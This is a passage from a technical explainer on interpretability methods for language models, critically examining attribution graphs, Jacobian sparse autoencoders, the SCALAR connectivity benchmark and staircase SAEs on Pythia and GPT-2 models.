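Curvature matters more when researchers remove several features together, as they often do when they test a circuit. On Li's trained SAEs, the margin graph's error rose from 0.287 for two removed features to 0.458 for 16. The standard graph's error for 16 was 0.551. On the main pair, removing 16 features means removing every active one, and the margin graph's error was slightly higher than the standard graph's (0.670 against 0.631). Farnik and colleagues used Jacobian SAEs to measure near-linearity in single MLP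 layers, so their result doesn't settle how a whole block responds to changes this large.

### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Researchers usually care about later features because they want to know what the model will do, so Li tested whether more accurate activations also give a more accurate prediction of the model's output. The prompts were phrases such as "The author near the cabinets", after which the verb should agree with "author". Using the main pair of SAEs, Li measured the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

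For each intervention, Li recorded the actual change in this difference. Li then returned to the original run, replaced the layer 4 activations with those that one of the graphs predicted, and ran the rest of the model. The SAE doesn't reconstruct layer 4 perfectly, so Li added back its reconstruction error from before the intervention. The table covers the 4,893 interventions that had more than a negligible effect.

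| Activations put into the model | Mean error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random entering features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| True activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error was almost twice the standard graph's and larger than the error from predicting no change. It failed the criteria that Li had fixed in advance. The standard graph wasn't good either, since its error was more than 60% of the error from predicting no change.

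The true activations also did badly, so wrong predictions can't be the main problem. Li attributes the poor results to the jumps, which happen in the SAE's description of the model and are much larger than the change in the model itself. When C replaces B in the example, the SAE's reconstruction loses 3.0 units of B's decoder vector and gains 2.9 units of C's. If these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by about 4.2, however little the residual stream has changed. In the intervened model, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess. Li's test kept the old error, so the excess remained.

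The measurements support this. The reconstructed change from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole change in the residual stream on the public TopK pairs, but only 0.045 times as long on the ReLU pair. Combining the true activations with the *new* reconstruction error necessarily reproduced the change in output exactly, because together they make up the model's real activation vector.

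The test shows that a feature can switch on in the next layer without a comparable change in what the model computes. This is not enough to conclude that the standard graph is the better guide to behaviour in general, because the test covers only one task, one pair of SAEs and changes to single features at the end of a prompt, and it penalizes any prediction that includes jumps. Li planned a second task, copying from earlier in a sequence, but dropped it because Pythia-70M was too poor at it.

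The same problem affects paths through several layers. Li tried to predict features two layers later by predicting the middle layer's feature activations, converting them back into a residual vector and using that vector to predict the final features. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, and it was still 0.996 with the true middle activations. A single derivative through both blocks, which bypasses the middle SAE, had an error of 0.053. Differentiating across both layers at once is therefore a better way to connect SAE features two layers apart, because a path through the middle features loses whatever the middle SAE fails to reconstruct.

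### Cost against running the model again

On an NVIDIA A100, the margin graph took longer than rerunning the block, even though a single set of derivatives covers many interventions and exact answers need a new run for each. For 48 interventions on one token of the main pair, the graph took 10.3 milliseconds and rerunning the block took 2.93. The graph was still slower at 768 interventions, the largest number Li timed. On an Apple M4 processor, it became faster at 192.

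Attribution graphs leave out suppressed features, so Ameisen and colleagues wanted a way to find inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active. The margin graph lists such features, but for neighbouring layers in a small model, rerunning the block gives the exact list in less time. The graph's remaining advantage is that it shows whether a feature became active because its own score rose or because a competitor's fell.

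### Graphs from different training seeds

The cutoff also complicates comparisons between SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds learn different features, so their graphs don't map directly onto each other. Li translated between them by writing each encoder and decoder vector of one SAE as a sparse combination of vectors from the other. If these combinations were exact, the translated graph would be exact too, because both graphs use the same model Jacobian.

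Li scored the translations on a scale where 1 is exact and 0 is no better than setting every connection to zero. For the connections among all features, the combinations scored 0.57, while matching features one to one scored 0.22. For the connections among the first SAE's active features, the combinations scored 0.85 when Li kept all of the second SAE's features, but 0.47 when Li kept only the active ones, as an ordinary attribution graph does.

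Most of the missing part came from inactive features just below the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. So two attribution graphs can look quite different partly because their SAEs have slightly different cutoffs, and the graphs will agree more if the comparison includes features just below the cutoff.

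## Jacobian sparse autoencoders

An ordinary SAE, like those Li tested, learns the features of one place in a model without regard to features elsewhere, so its training does not favour simple connections between layers. To encourage such connections, Farnik and colleagues introduced *Jacobian SAEs*. These come in pairs, with one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output, and training penalizes the derivatives of the output SAE's features with respect to the input SAE's features.

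"Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders: Sparsify Computations, Not Just Activations" compares understanding a neural network's computation to reading computer code. A programmer can understand a function with 5 arguments, but a function with 32,000 arguments is nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument has a clear name. Similarly, to make the network's computation understandable, each feature must be interpretable and depend on only a few others.

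### Sparse activations and dense connections

If both SAEs keep 32 features active, an MLP layer can connect up to 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of active features on a token. This is a tiny share of all the pairs between the two dictionaries but still a lot to interpret, and ordinary training does nothing to reduce the number. According to *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a forum post on a related method, a typical feature is slightly sensitive to many earlier features. These weak connections can add up to a large effect.

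How many of the 1,024 connections are strong depends partly on which features the SAEs have learned. Suppose that the input features A and B have the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations of 3 and 1, and that the layer happens to pass this input on unchanged. Here are two possible dictionaries for the output:

| Encoder vectors of the output features | Their activations | Derivatives for A | Derivatives for B | Sum of absolute derivatives |
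|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | 2.6 and 1.8 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.8 and −0.6 | 2.8 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 2.0 |

If each decoder vector equals the matching encoder vector, both dictionaries reconstruct the output exactly with two active features, so this token doesn't push ordinary training toward either one. But each output feature depends on both input features with the first dictionary and on only one with the second.

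### The function and the loss

Let x be the input of the MLP layer and y its output, and let z_in and z_out hold the feature activations of the two SAEs. Farnik and colleagues differentiate the function that leads from one set of activations to the other:

z_out = TopK(E · MLP(D · TopK(z_in) + b_D) + b_E)

D is the decoder matrix of the input SAE, E is the encoder matrix of the output SAE, and the b's are biases. From the inside out, the function turns the input features back into a vector, runs the MLP layer on it, and encodes the result as output features. The entry J_ij of its Jacobian is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j.

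Training minimizes

loss = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ / k²) × sum over all i and j of |J_ij|

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms make the SAEs accurate. The third makes the connections sparse, and λ determines how much this matters compared with accuracy. At most k² entries can be non-zero, so dividing by k² turns the sum into an average over the active pairs. The loss needs no term for the activations, because TopK already fixes how many features are active. With λ = 0, the result is two ordinary SAEs that learn independently.

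The absolute-value penalty pushes every entry towards zero equally hard, so it favours a few large entries over many medium ones. A penalty on the squares would push mostly on the large entries and hardly at all on the small ones. In the example above, the squares add up to 2 for both dictionaries, but the absolute values add up to less for the second. Farnik and colleagues tried about a dozen penalties and found one that seemed slightly better, but kept the absolute-value penalty for simplicity.

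The SAEs could also lower the penalty by rescaling their activations. If the input SAE halved its decoder vectors and doubled its activations, x̂ would stay the same but all the derivatives would halve. To prevent this, Farnik and colleagues rescale every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step.

They also changed what the MLP layer receives during training. At first they gave it the reconstruction x̂, as in the formula. The output SAE then had to learn from data that shifted whenever the input SAE changed and was meaningless at the start, when the input SAE was still untrained. Training became more stable when they gave the layer its real input x instead.

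Training Jacobian SAEs leaves the language model's weights fixed. This confused one reader of Farnik (2025), *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post announcing the paper. The reader thought the method simplified the SAEs rather than the model, and asked why one shouldn't prune the model's weights instead. Pruning would produce a different model, whereas Jacobian SAEs are meant to describe the existing one more simply. But the question does raise the real difficulty of establishing how much of the simplicity comes from the model and how much from the penalty.

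### From a trillion entries to 1,024

Calculating the Jacobian directly would be impractical because of its size. Farnik and colleagues give the example of a model with about 1,000 dimensions and SAEs with 32,000 features each. The Jacobian for each token then has 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a billion. A training batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion entries, which would take 4 terabytes at 4 bytes per entry.

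Almost all of these entries are zero, however, because an output feature that TopK has not selected has zero derivatives. The inner TopK leaves z_in unchanged, since z_in has only k active features, but it makes the derivatives with respect to inactive input features zero. Without it, these derivatives could be non-zero, even though activating another feature would give k + 1 active features, which the input SAE can't produce. With k = 32, this leaves 1,024 entries per token, a millionth of the original number.

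The second saving is a formula for these entries. Automatic differentiation, the standard software method, would need a separate backward pass for each of the k active output features. For the simple kind of MLP layer in GPT-2 and Pythia, the chain rule gives all the entries at once:

J_active = (E_active W₂) × diag(slopes) × (W₁ D_active)

E_active contains the encoder vectors of the active output features, and D_active the decoder vectors of the active input features. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP layer's input and output weights. The diagonal matrix in the middle contains the slope of each neuron's activation function at its current input. The first bracket has k rows and one column per neuron, and the last has one row per neuron and k columns, so the product is k × k. The calculation takes three matrix multiplications.

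The formula also separates the fixed part of a connection from the part that depends on the input. Each neuron contributes the product of three numbers: how strongly the input feature drives the neuron, the slope of the neuron's activation function, and how strongly the neuron drives the output feature. The first and last are virtual weights, so only the slopes and the set of active features change from token to token. If the slopes never changed, the whole connection would be a virtual weight too.

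Changes in the neurons' slopes can change the derivative a lot. Suppose two neurons connect a pair of features, and the fixed parts of their contributions are 0.6 and −0.5. When both neurons have a slope of 1, the derivative is 0.1. If the second neuron's slope is 0 instead, the derivative is 0.6, and if only the first neuron's slope is 0, the derivative is −0.5. So a connection can look weak on one token because two strong contributions cancel.

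Across ten runs of each on Pythia-70M, with 100 million tokens per run, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would presumably take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty adds only about 9% to the training time.

### Results on Pythia models

The main results are for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, with k = 32 and 65,536 features in each dictionary. Farnik and colleagues trained the SAEs on 300 million tokens and calculated the Jacobians on another 10 million. Far fewer of the 1,024 Jacobian entries exceeded each of several small thresholds with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary SAEs. The pattern was the same in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.

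Counting the Jacobian entries above a threshold can overstate sparsity, because a penalty on their size can shrink all of them without changing their relative sizes. For example, the entries 0.4, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 all exceed a threshold of 0.01. Multiplied by 0.4, they become 0.16, 0.008, 0.008 and 0.008, and only the first still exceeds the threshold.

Farnik and colleagues therefore also measured the Jacobian's overall size with several norms. Some norms depend on all the entries, while others depend mainly on the few largest. Uniform shrinkage would lower them all by the same proportion. In Pythia-70M, the norms that depend mainly on the largest entries fell much less than the others. The researchers conclude that the entries shrank slightly but that most of the effect is real sparsity.

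Too strong a penalty makes the SAEs less accurate. Farnik and colleagues measured how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations and how much worse the model's predictions became when the reconstructions replaced the originals. With a small λ, a pair behaved much like two ordinary SAEs. With λ above 1, all the quality measures got worse. Intermediate values made the Jacobian much sparser with little loss of quality, and the researchers chose λ = 0.5 for Pythia-410M and λ = 1 for the smaller models.

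Nearly all the damage from a large λ occurred in the output SAE, and the researchers could not explain why. Reconstructions were also generally worse in the middle layers than in early and late ones when every layer used the same settings. The researchers suspect that each layer needs its own. In *SCALAR*, an independent benchmark, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) likewise found that Jacobian SAEs did better than ordinary ones in some layers and worse in others.

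Sparser connections would be of little use if the features became harder to understand. To test whether they did, the researchers had one language model describe each feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, and another use the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature. Jacobian and ordinary SAEs had very similar scores. This is some evidence, though not strong, that their features are equally understandable, because an earlier paper from the same group had found that SAEs score about as well on randomly initialized models as on trained ones.

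### Trained and random models

Farnik and colleagues also used a control for the Jacobian, replacing the model's trained weights with random ones and training both kinds of SAE on it. If the penalty could produce sparse connections in any network, sparsity would tell us little about what a model has learned. With either kind of SAE, Jacobians were much sparser in the trained model than in the random one. Switching from ordinary to Jacobian SAEs also improved sparsity more in the trained model.

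Jacob Drori raised two objections in the comments on the forum post. The first again concerns scale. If training only multiplied the MLP layer's output by a small constant, all the Jacobian entries would shrink, fewer would exceed the thresholds, and the trained layer would seem to have sparser connections than the random one, although it would compute the same thing. The norms don't answer this objection, because Farnik and colleagues used them to compare the two kinds of SAE, not trained and random models.

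Drori's second objection applies even to measures that ignore overall scale. Stretching the model's activations along the direction of one output feature would increase that feature's activations and its derivatives with respect to the input features. The connections into that feature would become stronger relative to others, even though the computation hadn't changed.

Farnik agreed with much of this. He thought that dividing by the Euclidean norm would not help much, because that norm depends too heavily on the many small entries, but that dividing by the largest entry might. He also replied that the comparison with random models was not a central claim and that a revision might include more statistics on it. The paper's published abstract nevertheless presents sparse connections as something that models learn through training. The evidence suggests they do, but a comparison that corrects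 for scale would make it much more convincing.

### What the strongest connections look like

The paper gives examples of some of the strongest connections in Pythia-410M, ranked by average absolute derivative. Most of these connect two features that respond to nearly the same thing. One pair is active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn" just before "'t". Other pairs respond to "non-", to parts of German names and to text about restaurants and food.

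The attributions vary a lot between these pairs:

| Pair | Derivative | Input activation | Attribution | Output activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before "'t" | 0.40 | 19.4 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| "non-" | 0.25 | 16.6 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| "there" | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.7 |

The numbers for each pair are the largest values in a single passage, so they may come from different tokens. In the first two pairs, the input feature alone could account for all of the output feature's activation. In the third pair, it supplies only about 4%, although the derivative is nearly as large as in the first. This input feature is weakly active on "there" and strongly active on a following verb such as "may" or "would", while the output feature is active on both.

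The activations don't predict the derivatives well. In a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70M, the correlations between a derivative and the activations of its two features were mostly around 0.1.

The examples are easy to understand, but they tell us little about what the MLP layer computes, because the output features mostly repeat the input features. A connection that combined several input features into a new one would be much more informative. Farnik and colleagues say that interpreting these pairs is subtle and complex, and leave it to future work. When a reader said that the paper needed a clear improvement in interpretability or a compelling example, Farnik agreed and blamed a lack of engineering time.

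### How linear the layer is

Penalizing derivatives makes sense only if a small derivative means that even large changes in the input feature have little effect on the output feature. Farnik and colleagues argue that this is usually true because the function between the two SAEs is close to linear.

Their first test varies one input feature, holds the others at their values on one token, and plots the activation of one output feature. They did this for 10,000 pairs of active features. In most cases they varied the input feature from 0 to 5, which covers most of the activations they observed. The relationship was linear for 88% of the pairs, had the shape of a JumpReLU for 10%, and had some other shape for 2%. Linear relationships were more common with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary SAEs.

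The second test uses a single large change. Farnik and colleagues took 10 million pairs of input and output features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, with both features in each pair active on the same token. They subtracted 1 from the input feature's activation and compared the size of the resulting change in the output feature with the size of the derivative. The two were nearly equal for 97.7% of the pairs.

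In most of the remaining cases, the derivative was close to zero but the output feature changed a lot. Farnik and colleagues attribute this to the JumpReLU shapes. If the input feature is just above the threshold, subtracting 1 moves it below, and the output feature drops to zero. The output SAE's TopK rule probably causes this.

The 97.7% figure is less impressive than it seems, because the test counts every pair equally and Jacobian SAEs are designed to make most derivatives nearly zero. For most pairs, the derivative therefore only has to predict little or no change. The errors are concentrated in the pairs with larger changes.

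They are also frequent enough to matter. Each input feature has 32 active output features, and 2.3% of 32 is about 0.7, so subtracting 1 from a single input feature changes on average about 0.7 output features in a way the derivative does not predict. This fits well with the changes of selection that Li measured in SAEs on neighbouring layers. The test includes only pairs in which both features were active beforehand, so it also leaves out output features that become active after the change.

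Subtracting 1 from a feature's activation is a large change for most features but not all. The median activation was 2.5, so the test lowers a typical activation by 40%, but it lowers the activation of the feature that responds to "didn", which was 19.4, by only about 5%. Removing such a feature completely would be a much harder test.

The tests also change only one feature at a time. Suppose an output feature computes the product of two input features, a and b. If b is fixed at 4, the output is a straight line in a with a slope of 4. Subtracting 1 from a then lowers the output by 4, so the product would pass both tests. But on a token where b is 0, the slope is 0, and changing a has no effect. An MLP layer can therefore look linear on every token and still have derivatives that vary greatly between tokens.

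These results support only the narrower conclusion that, on a given token, if the derivative of an output feature with respect to an input feature is close to zero, a moderate change to that input feature alone will usually not affect the output feature. Farnik and colleagues point out that a sparse Jacobian doesn't prove that there are few connections, although having few connections always makes the Jacobian sparse.

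### Near-zero connections

TopK sets inactive features to exactly zero, but the penalty on the Jacobian only shrinks its entries, each of which is a sum over all the neurons in the layer. Drawing a circuit therefore requires choosing a threshold and ignoring the connections below it.

The ignored connections can add up. With Jacobian SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the median pair of features had an average absolute derivative of 0.0087, just below the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers often use. If an output feature has 31 such connections, all positive, and each input feature has an activation of 2.5, their attributions add up to 0.67. This is almost as much as the 0.75 that a single strong connection of 0.3 would contribute at the same activation. In practice, positive and negative contributions will partly cancel, but the circuit doesn't show by how much. The problem is smaller in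 Pythia-410M, where the median was 0.0007.

Farnik acknowledges in the forum post that the graphs may also miss important causal connections, because the penalty only roughly approximates what researchers want. They had no established way to check whether a sparse graph matches the model's computation.

### Why the connections don't form a global circuit

The penalty applies to one token at a time, so it doesn't reward the SAEs for reusing the same connections across tokens. Suppose an output feature has one strong connection of 0.3 on each of 100 tokens. The penalty is the same whether that connection always comes from one input feature or from 100 different ones. One can describe the output feature in a sentence in the first case, but in the second it is as hard to understand as a function with too many arguments, even though its connections look sparse on every token.

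The post on sparsely connected transcoders makes the same point and describes the Jacobian as sparse only in a weak sense. Its method instead uses masks that keep or remove each connection for all inputs.

Farnik and colleagues collected some data on how much connections vary. For every pair of features that was active together at least once in a sample of 10,000 web documents, they calculated the average absolute derivative and its standard deviation. The table gives the median over all pairs.

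| Model and layer | Tokens with both features active | Average absolute derivative | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0018 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0009 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 6 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |

The standard deviations are about 20% to 30% of the averages, which suggests that the connection between two features is often fairly stable when both are active, and more stable than one might expect given that the slopes can change. But the median pair was active together on only two to six tokens, far too few to estimate how much a connection varies. Those tokens may also come from similar passages, in which case the neurons would have similar slopes.

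Even if every derivative were constant, sparsity on each token would not establish a global circuit, because the active pairs of features change with the text. The two dictionaries for Pythia-410M have 4.3 billion possible pairs, of which at most 1,024 can have a non-zero derivative on any token. Establishing a global circuit would require showing that each output feature has only a few strong inputs over a large body of text, which Farnik and colleagues did not measure.

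In a summary of their paper for general readers, Farnik and colleagues describe the surviving connections as "a small, readable circuit". That is fair for the strong connections on one token, but there is no evidence yet that it holds for the whole layer.

### Which layers the method covers

Farnik and colleagues acknowledge the method's limitations. It works on one MLP layer at a time and doesn't cover attention, so it can't trace a circuit through the whole model. It also depends on TopK, which can produce features that are active on a large share of tokens. With other activation functions, the number of active features would vary between tokens, and so would the size of the Jacobian. They consider this solvable but inconvenient.

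Normalization is another obstacle, because the closed form starts from the vector that the MLP layer receives after normalization. Starting from the residual stream requires differentiating through the normalization too, where each output depends on all the inputs. Fillingham and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so they replaced the normalization in their small model with a function that acts on each coordinate separately.

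The biggest practical question is whether the method works on current models, most of which use gated layers. The Jacobian of a gated layer has an extra term, but Farnik and colleagues expect the formula to be fairly easy to adapt. Dunefsky doubted in a comment that this would be enough. There is some evidence that transcoders work less well on gated layers, perhaps because the gates can represent more complicated functions. Jacobian SAEs might fail to find sparse connections for the same reason.

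Farnik and colleagues argue that no meaningful numerical comparison can yet show whether Jacobian SAEs find better circuits than transcoders, because the two methods are used to answer different questions. A transcoder feature shows that the layer does something related to a concept, while a Jacobian SAE shows which input features a particular output feature depends on. Unlike transcoders, Jacobian SAEs keep the model's own MLP layer, so every connection passes through its neurons. One therefore can't read the connections from the weights alone, but has to run the model to learn the slopes of the neurons' activation functions.

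## Testing how many connections are needed

A Jacobian with few large entries suggests that a circuit needs few connections, but doesn't prove it. A more direct test is to cut the weak connections and see whether the model behaves the same. Fillingham and colleagues built a benchmark for this, called SCALAR (Sparse Connectivity Assessment of Latent Activation Relationships). It measures how much a model's output changes as researchers cut more of the connections between two SAEs at different depths of the model.

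SCALAR keeps the same connections for every token and prompt, whereas the penalty for Jacobian SAEs applies to one token at a time. SCALAR therefore comes closer to testing for a global circuit, although the strength of each connection can still vary with the input.

### Scoring and cutting connections

Most of the experiments use a transformer with 216,000 parameters, four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, which predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. An ordinary SAE for this model has 512 features, so a pair has 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible connections. The benchmark has five steps:

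1. Use integrated gradients to attribute the activation of each later feature to the earlier features. Do this on 576 samples, and score each connection by the root mean square of its attributions.
2. Keep the n connections with the highest scores.
3. Recompute each later feature separately. Set every earlier feature that has no remaining connection to it to zero, run the layers in between, encode the result with the second SAE, and record only the activation of that one later feature.
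4. Put the recomputed features together, run the rest of the model, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the new ones. Average this over 50 prompts.
5. Repeat for 35 values of n, from 1 to 262,144, and plot the divergence against n. The area under this *ablation curve* is the score, and lower is better.

The third step makes it possible to cut a connection without removing a feature, so an earlier feature can lose its effect on one later feature and keep its effect on another. However, each run applies the TopK rule to a different set of scores, so the combined result can have more or fewer than k active features. This difference could affect the results, since many features are close to the cutoff in Li's measurements.

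The integrated gradients start with all the earlier features at zero and raise them together to their actual activations:

attribution(s → t) = activation of s × average derivative of t with respect to s along the way

This attribution can still differ from the effect of cutting one connection. In the two-dimensional example with one neuron, the neuron stays on along the whole path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so A's attribution is still 1.5, but removing A lowers T by only 1. If the attributions rank the connections poorly, the benchmark keeps the wrong ones and the circuit looks denser than it is.

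The root mean square gives extra weight to connections that are occasionally strong. A connection with an attribution of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere scores 1, twice as much as one with an attribution of 0.5 on every token. The ranking also doesn't account for the later feature's effect on the output, so a strong connection into a feature with no effect still ranks high. Fillingham and colleagues found almost identical scores when they repeated the calculation on another random sample, so the ranking is reliable for typical text, but a connection that matters only in rare contexts can still rank low.

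### Absolute and relative scores

The *absolute score* is the area, and the *relative score* is that area divided by the number of possible connections between the two SAEs. Fillingham and colleagues report both because each can mislead.

Suppose two SAEs have 10 features each, giving 100 possible connections between them, of which 20 matter. With no connections, the divergence is 1.0. It falls in a straight line to 0.2 at 20 connections and stays there. The remaining 0.2 comes from the SAEs' imperfect reconstruction of the model's activations. The area under the curve is 12 for the first 20 connections and 16 for the other 80, or 28 in total. The table compares this pair with a smaller pair that needs all its connections, and with a version whose second SAE has 10 extra features that are never active.

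| SAE pair | Possible connections | Connections needed | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 20 | 28 | 0.28 |
| Smaller, 5 features each | 25 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Original with 10 inactive features | 200 | 20 | 48 | 0.24 |
| The same, with the curve stopped at 100 | 200 | 20 | 28 | 0.14 |

The smaller pair has the best absolute score, although none of its connections can be removed. The inactive features improve the relative score without changing the circuit. In the last row, the area covers only the first 100 connections but is still divided by 200 to give the relative score, so the inactive features halve the score.

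Neither score is very informative about circuits small enough to read. The first 1,000 connections take up less than 0.4% of the width of the real ablation curves, so the area depends mostly on circuits with tens or hundreds of thousands of connections.

### Staircase SAEs

Many connections between layers may only pass a feature along. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared the features of separately trained SAEs on neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small. They found, for example, a feature for panic in each of the first six layers, with correlations of at least 0.96 between one layer and the next. But more than half of the features at each layer, and up to about 80% in later layers, had no such close match in the next layer.

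Training each layer's SAE separately can make a circuit look complicated where the model only passes information along. For example, suppose one SAE has a single feature for panic, while the next has one for panic attacks and another for stock market panic. The circuit shows one feature connected to two others, even though the model may have carried the same information forward unchanged.

*Staircase SAEs*, which Fillingham and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, let later layers reuse the features of earlier ones. All layers share one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix. In the small model, the first SAE uses the first 512 features, and each later SAE uses all the features of the previous one plus the next 512. Each layer has its own biases, so it can turn off an earlier feature by giving it a large negative bias. The whole set has about 1.5% more parameters than separate SAEs with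 512 features each.

If a layer passes a feature along unchanged, the circuit can now show this as a single connection from the feature to itself. The training loss measures only reconstruction, so it doesn't directly reward such connections, but 55% to 75% of the active features at a given layer still came from earlier layers' groups. This reuse depended on letting every layer adjust all the features it uses. When each layer could adjust only its own new group, later layers hardly used the earlier features, and the SAEs were less accurate than ordinary ones.

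Reusing a feature's vectors doesn't guarantee that the feature stays active from layer to layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on all the layers of a model. They found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and at a different layer for another token, although they had expected features to remain active once they appeared. Features were active at several layers more often in larger models. A staircase SAE could likewise reuse a feature at different layers for different tokens without the feature staying active from one layer to the next for any of them.

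### Results on the small model

Fillingham and colleagues compared Jacobian SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs across each MLP layer. They compared staircase SAEs with TopK SAEs across the MLP block, which adds normalization and the path along the residual stream, and across the whole transformer block, which also includes attention. The table shows the improvement over TopK, so a negative number means a worse score than TopK.

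| SAE type and location | 1st layer | 2nd layer | 3rd layer | 4th layer | Published total | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, MLP layer (both scores) | −602% | 25% | 10% | −14% | 8.5% | 1% |
| Staircase, MLP block, absolute | 55% | −2% | −7% | −10% | 19.2% | 3% |
| Staircase, MLP block, relative | 78% | 49% | 47% | 45% | 59.7% | 52% |
| Staircase, transformer block, absolute | 7% | −65% | −107% | −126% | −29.5% | −64% |
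| Staircase, transformer block, relative | 53% | 73% | 83% | 89% | 63.2% | 72% |

The last two columns differ because the published totals appear to contain a mistake. Fillingham and colleagues list the scores for the first two layers in units of 10,000 and those for the last two in units of 100,000. You get their totals only by adding the listed numbers without converting them to the same unit. With the conversion, the 8.54% improvement from Jacobian SAEs shrinks to about 1%, well within the margin of error.

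The results for single layers don't have this problem. Jacobian SAEs did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. The −602% in the first layer is a small change in absolute terms, since the score rose only from about 1,000 to 6,900, while TopK's scores in the last two layers were above 130,000. Cutting connections in the first MLP layer hardly affects the output with either kind of SAE.

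The staircase results are weaker than they look from the relative scores. A staircase pair across an MLP block has twice as many possible connections as a TopK pair, but the researchers stopped both curves at 262,144 connections. Adding 512 inactive features to a TopK pair would therefore improve its relative score by 50%, as in the last row of the example. Staircase SAEs improved the score by more than 50% only in the first layer.

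For whole transformer blocks, staircase SAEs have 2, 6, 12 and 20 times as many possible connections as TopK across the four layers. Inactive features alone would give improvements of 50%, 83%, 92% and 95%, and staircase SAEs again exceeded these figures only in the first layer. In the other three layers, they needed more connections than TopK to preserve the output equally well, or preserved it less well with the same number. So the benchmark gives little evidence that reusing features makes circuits sparser beyond the first layer.

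Another advantage of staircase SAEs is that replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions increased its loss less than using reconstructions from ordinary SAEs with about the same number of parameters.

### Why attention rules out the Jacobian penalty

The comparison leaves out Jacobian SAEs across whole transformer blocks because training them would take too much memory. Because of attention, the Jacobian must include derivatives between tokens as well as within each one. For a 1,024-token text in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions per token, the full Jacobian has (1,024 × 768)² entries, or about 600 billion. Storing it would take about 2.25 terabytes, and training would need a new one for every text.

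The route along the residual stream is much easier to include. With normalization replaced by a function that acts on each coordinate separately, Fillingham and colleagues derived this formula for an MLP block:

J_active = E_active (I + W₂ × diag(neuron slopes) × W₁ × diag(normalization slopes)) D_active

The identity matrix I contributes the virtual weight, and the other term contributes the part that passes through the neurons.

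Li later calculated Jacobians across whole transformer blocks, one token at a time, holding fixed everything that attention reads from earlier tokens. This avoids the huge table but leaves out the effects of one token on another. Li used this method to measure connections between SAEs that were already trained, which takes less computation than recalculating the Jacobians throughout training.

### GPT-2 small

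Fillingham and colleagues repeated the comparison of staircase and TopK SAEs on three MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Staircase SAEs improved the relative score by 47%, 46% and 22%, or 38.7% in total. The scores can be combined because they are all in the same unit. The absolute score, however, was 22.6% worse.

The researchers take this as evidence that their findings carry over to realistic models. But a staircase pair again has twice as many possible connections, so inactive features alone would have improved the relative score by 50%. The staircase SAEs did not improve it by that much in any of the three blocks.

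The test was also much smaller, using three prompts and keeping at most 1 million of the 604 million possible connections between two ordinary SAEs. Dividing the absolute scores by 1 million gives an average divergence of about 6 to 10. In nats, a divergence of 6 means that the cut-down model typically gives the next token about 400 times less probability than the original does. The test therefore compares circuits that have mostly stopped working, so it doesn't show which kind of SAE would need fewer connections to work well.

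Staircase features seem to be no harder to understand than TopK features. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each kind from GPT-2 small, people preferred the TopK feature 348 times and the staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

### Sparse Jacobians and sparse circuits

Farnik and colleagues consider a sparse Jacobian a good approximation of a sparse circuit. The penalty may reduce the number of connections needed, but it may also make the SAEs less accurate, so a test of this claim has to separate the two effects. The ordinary score combines them because it compares each circuit with the original model.

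Fillingham and colleagues also scored each circuit against the model with its activations replaced by both SAEs' reconstructions. This score mostly measures the effect of cutting connections. The table shows both scores for two layers and three values of the penalty strength λ.

| Layer | λ | Compared with the original model | Compared with the model using both SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0 (ordinary SAEs) | 157,000 | 103,000 |
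| 3rd | 0.0033 | 142,000 | 71,000 |
| 3rd | 0.01 | 403,000 | 9,500 |
| 4th | 0 (ordinary SAEs) | 135,000 | 39,000 |
| 4th | 0.0033 | 170,000 | 76,000 |
| 4th | 0.01 | 211,000 | 56,000 |

In the third layer, the strongest penalty lowers the second score by more than 90%, so a small share of the connections is enough to reproduce what the SAEs describe. But it also makes the SAEs so inaccurate that the circuit describes the original model less well than it does without the penalty. In the fourth layer, the penalty makes both scores worse, so the SAEs' loss of accuracy can't fully explain the worse results. A sparse Jacobian is therefore a useful stand-in for a sparse circuit in some layers but not in others.

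One possible reason is that a fixed circuit has to include every connection that matters on any token, while the penalty only favours having few connections on each token. The benchmark doesn't show whether this explains the fourth layer.

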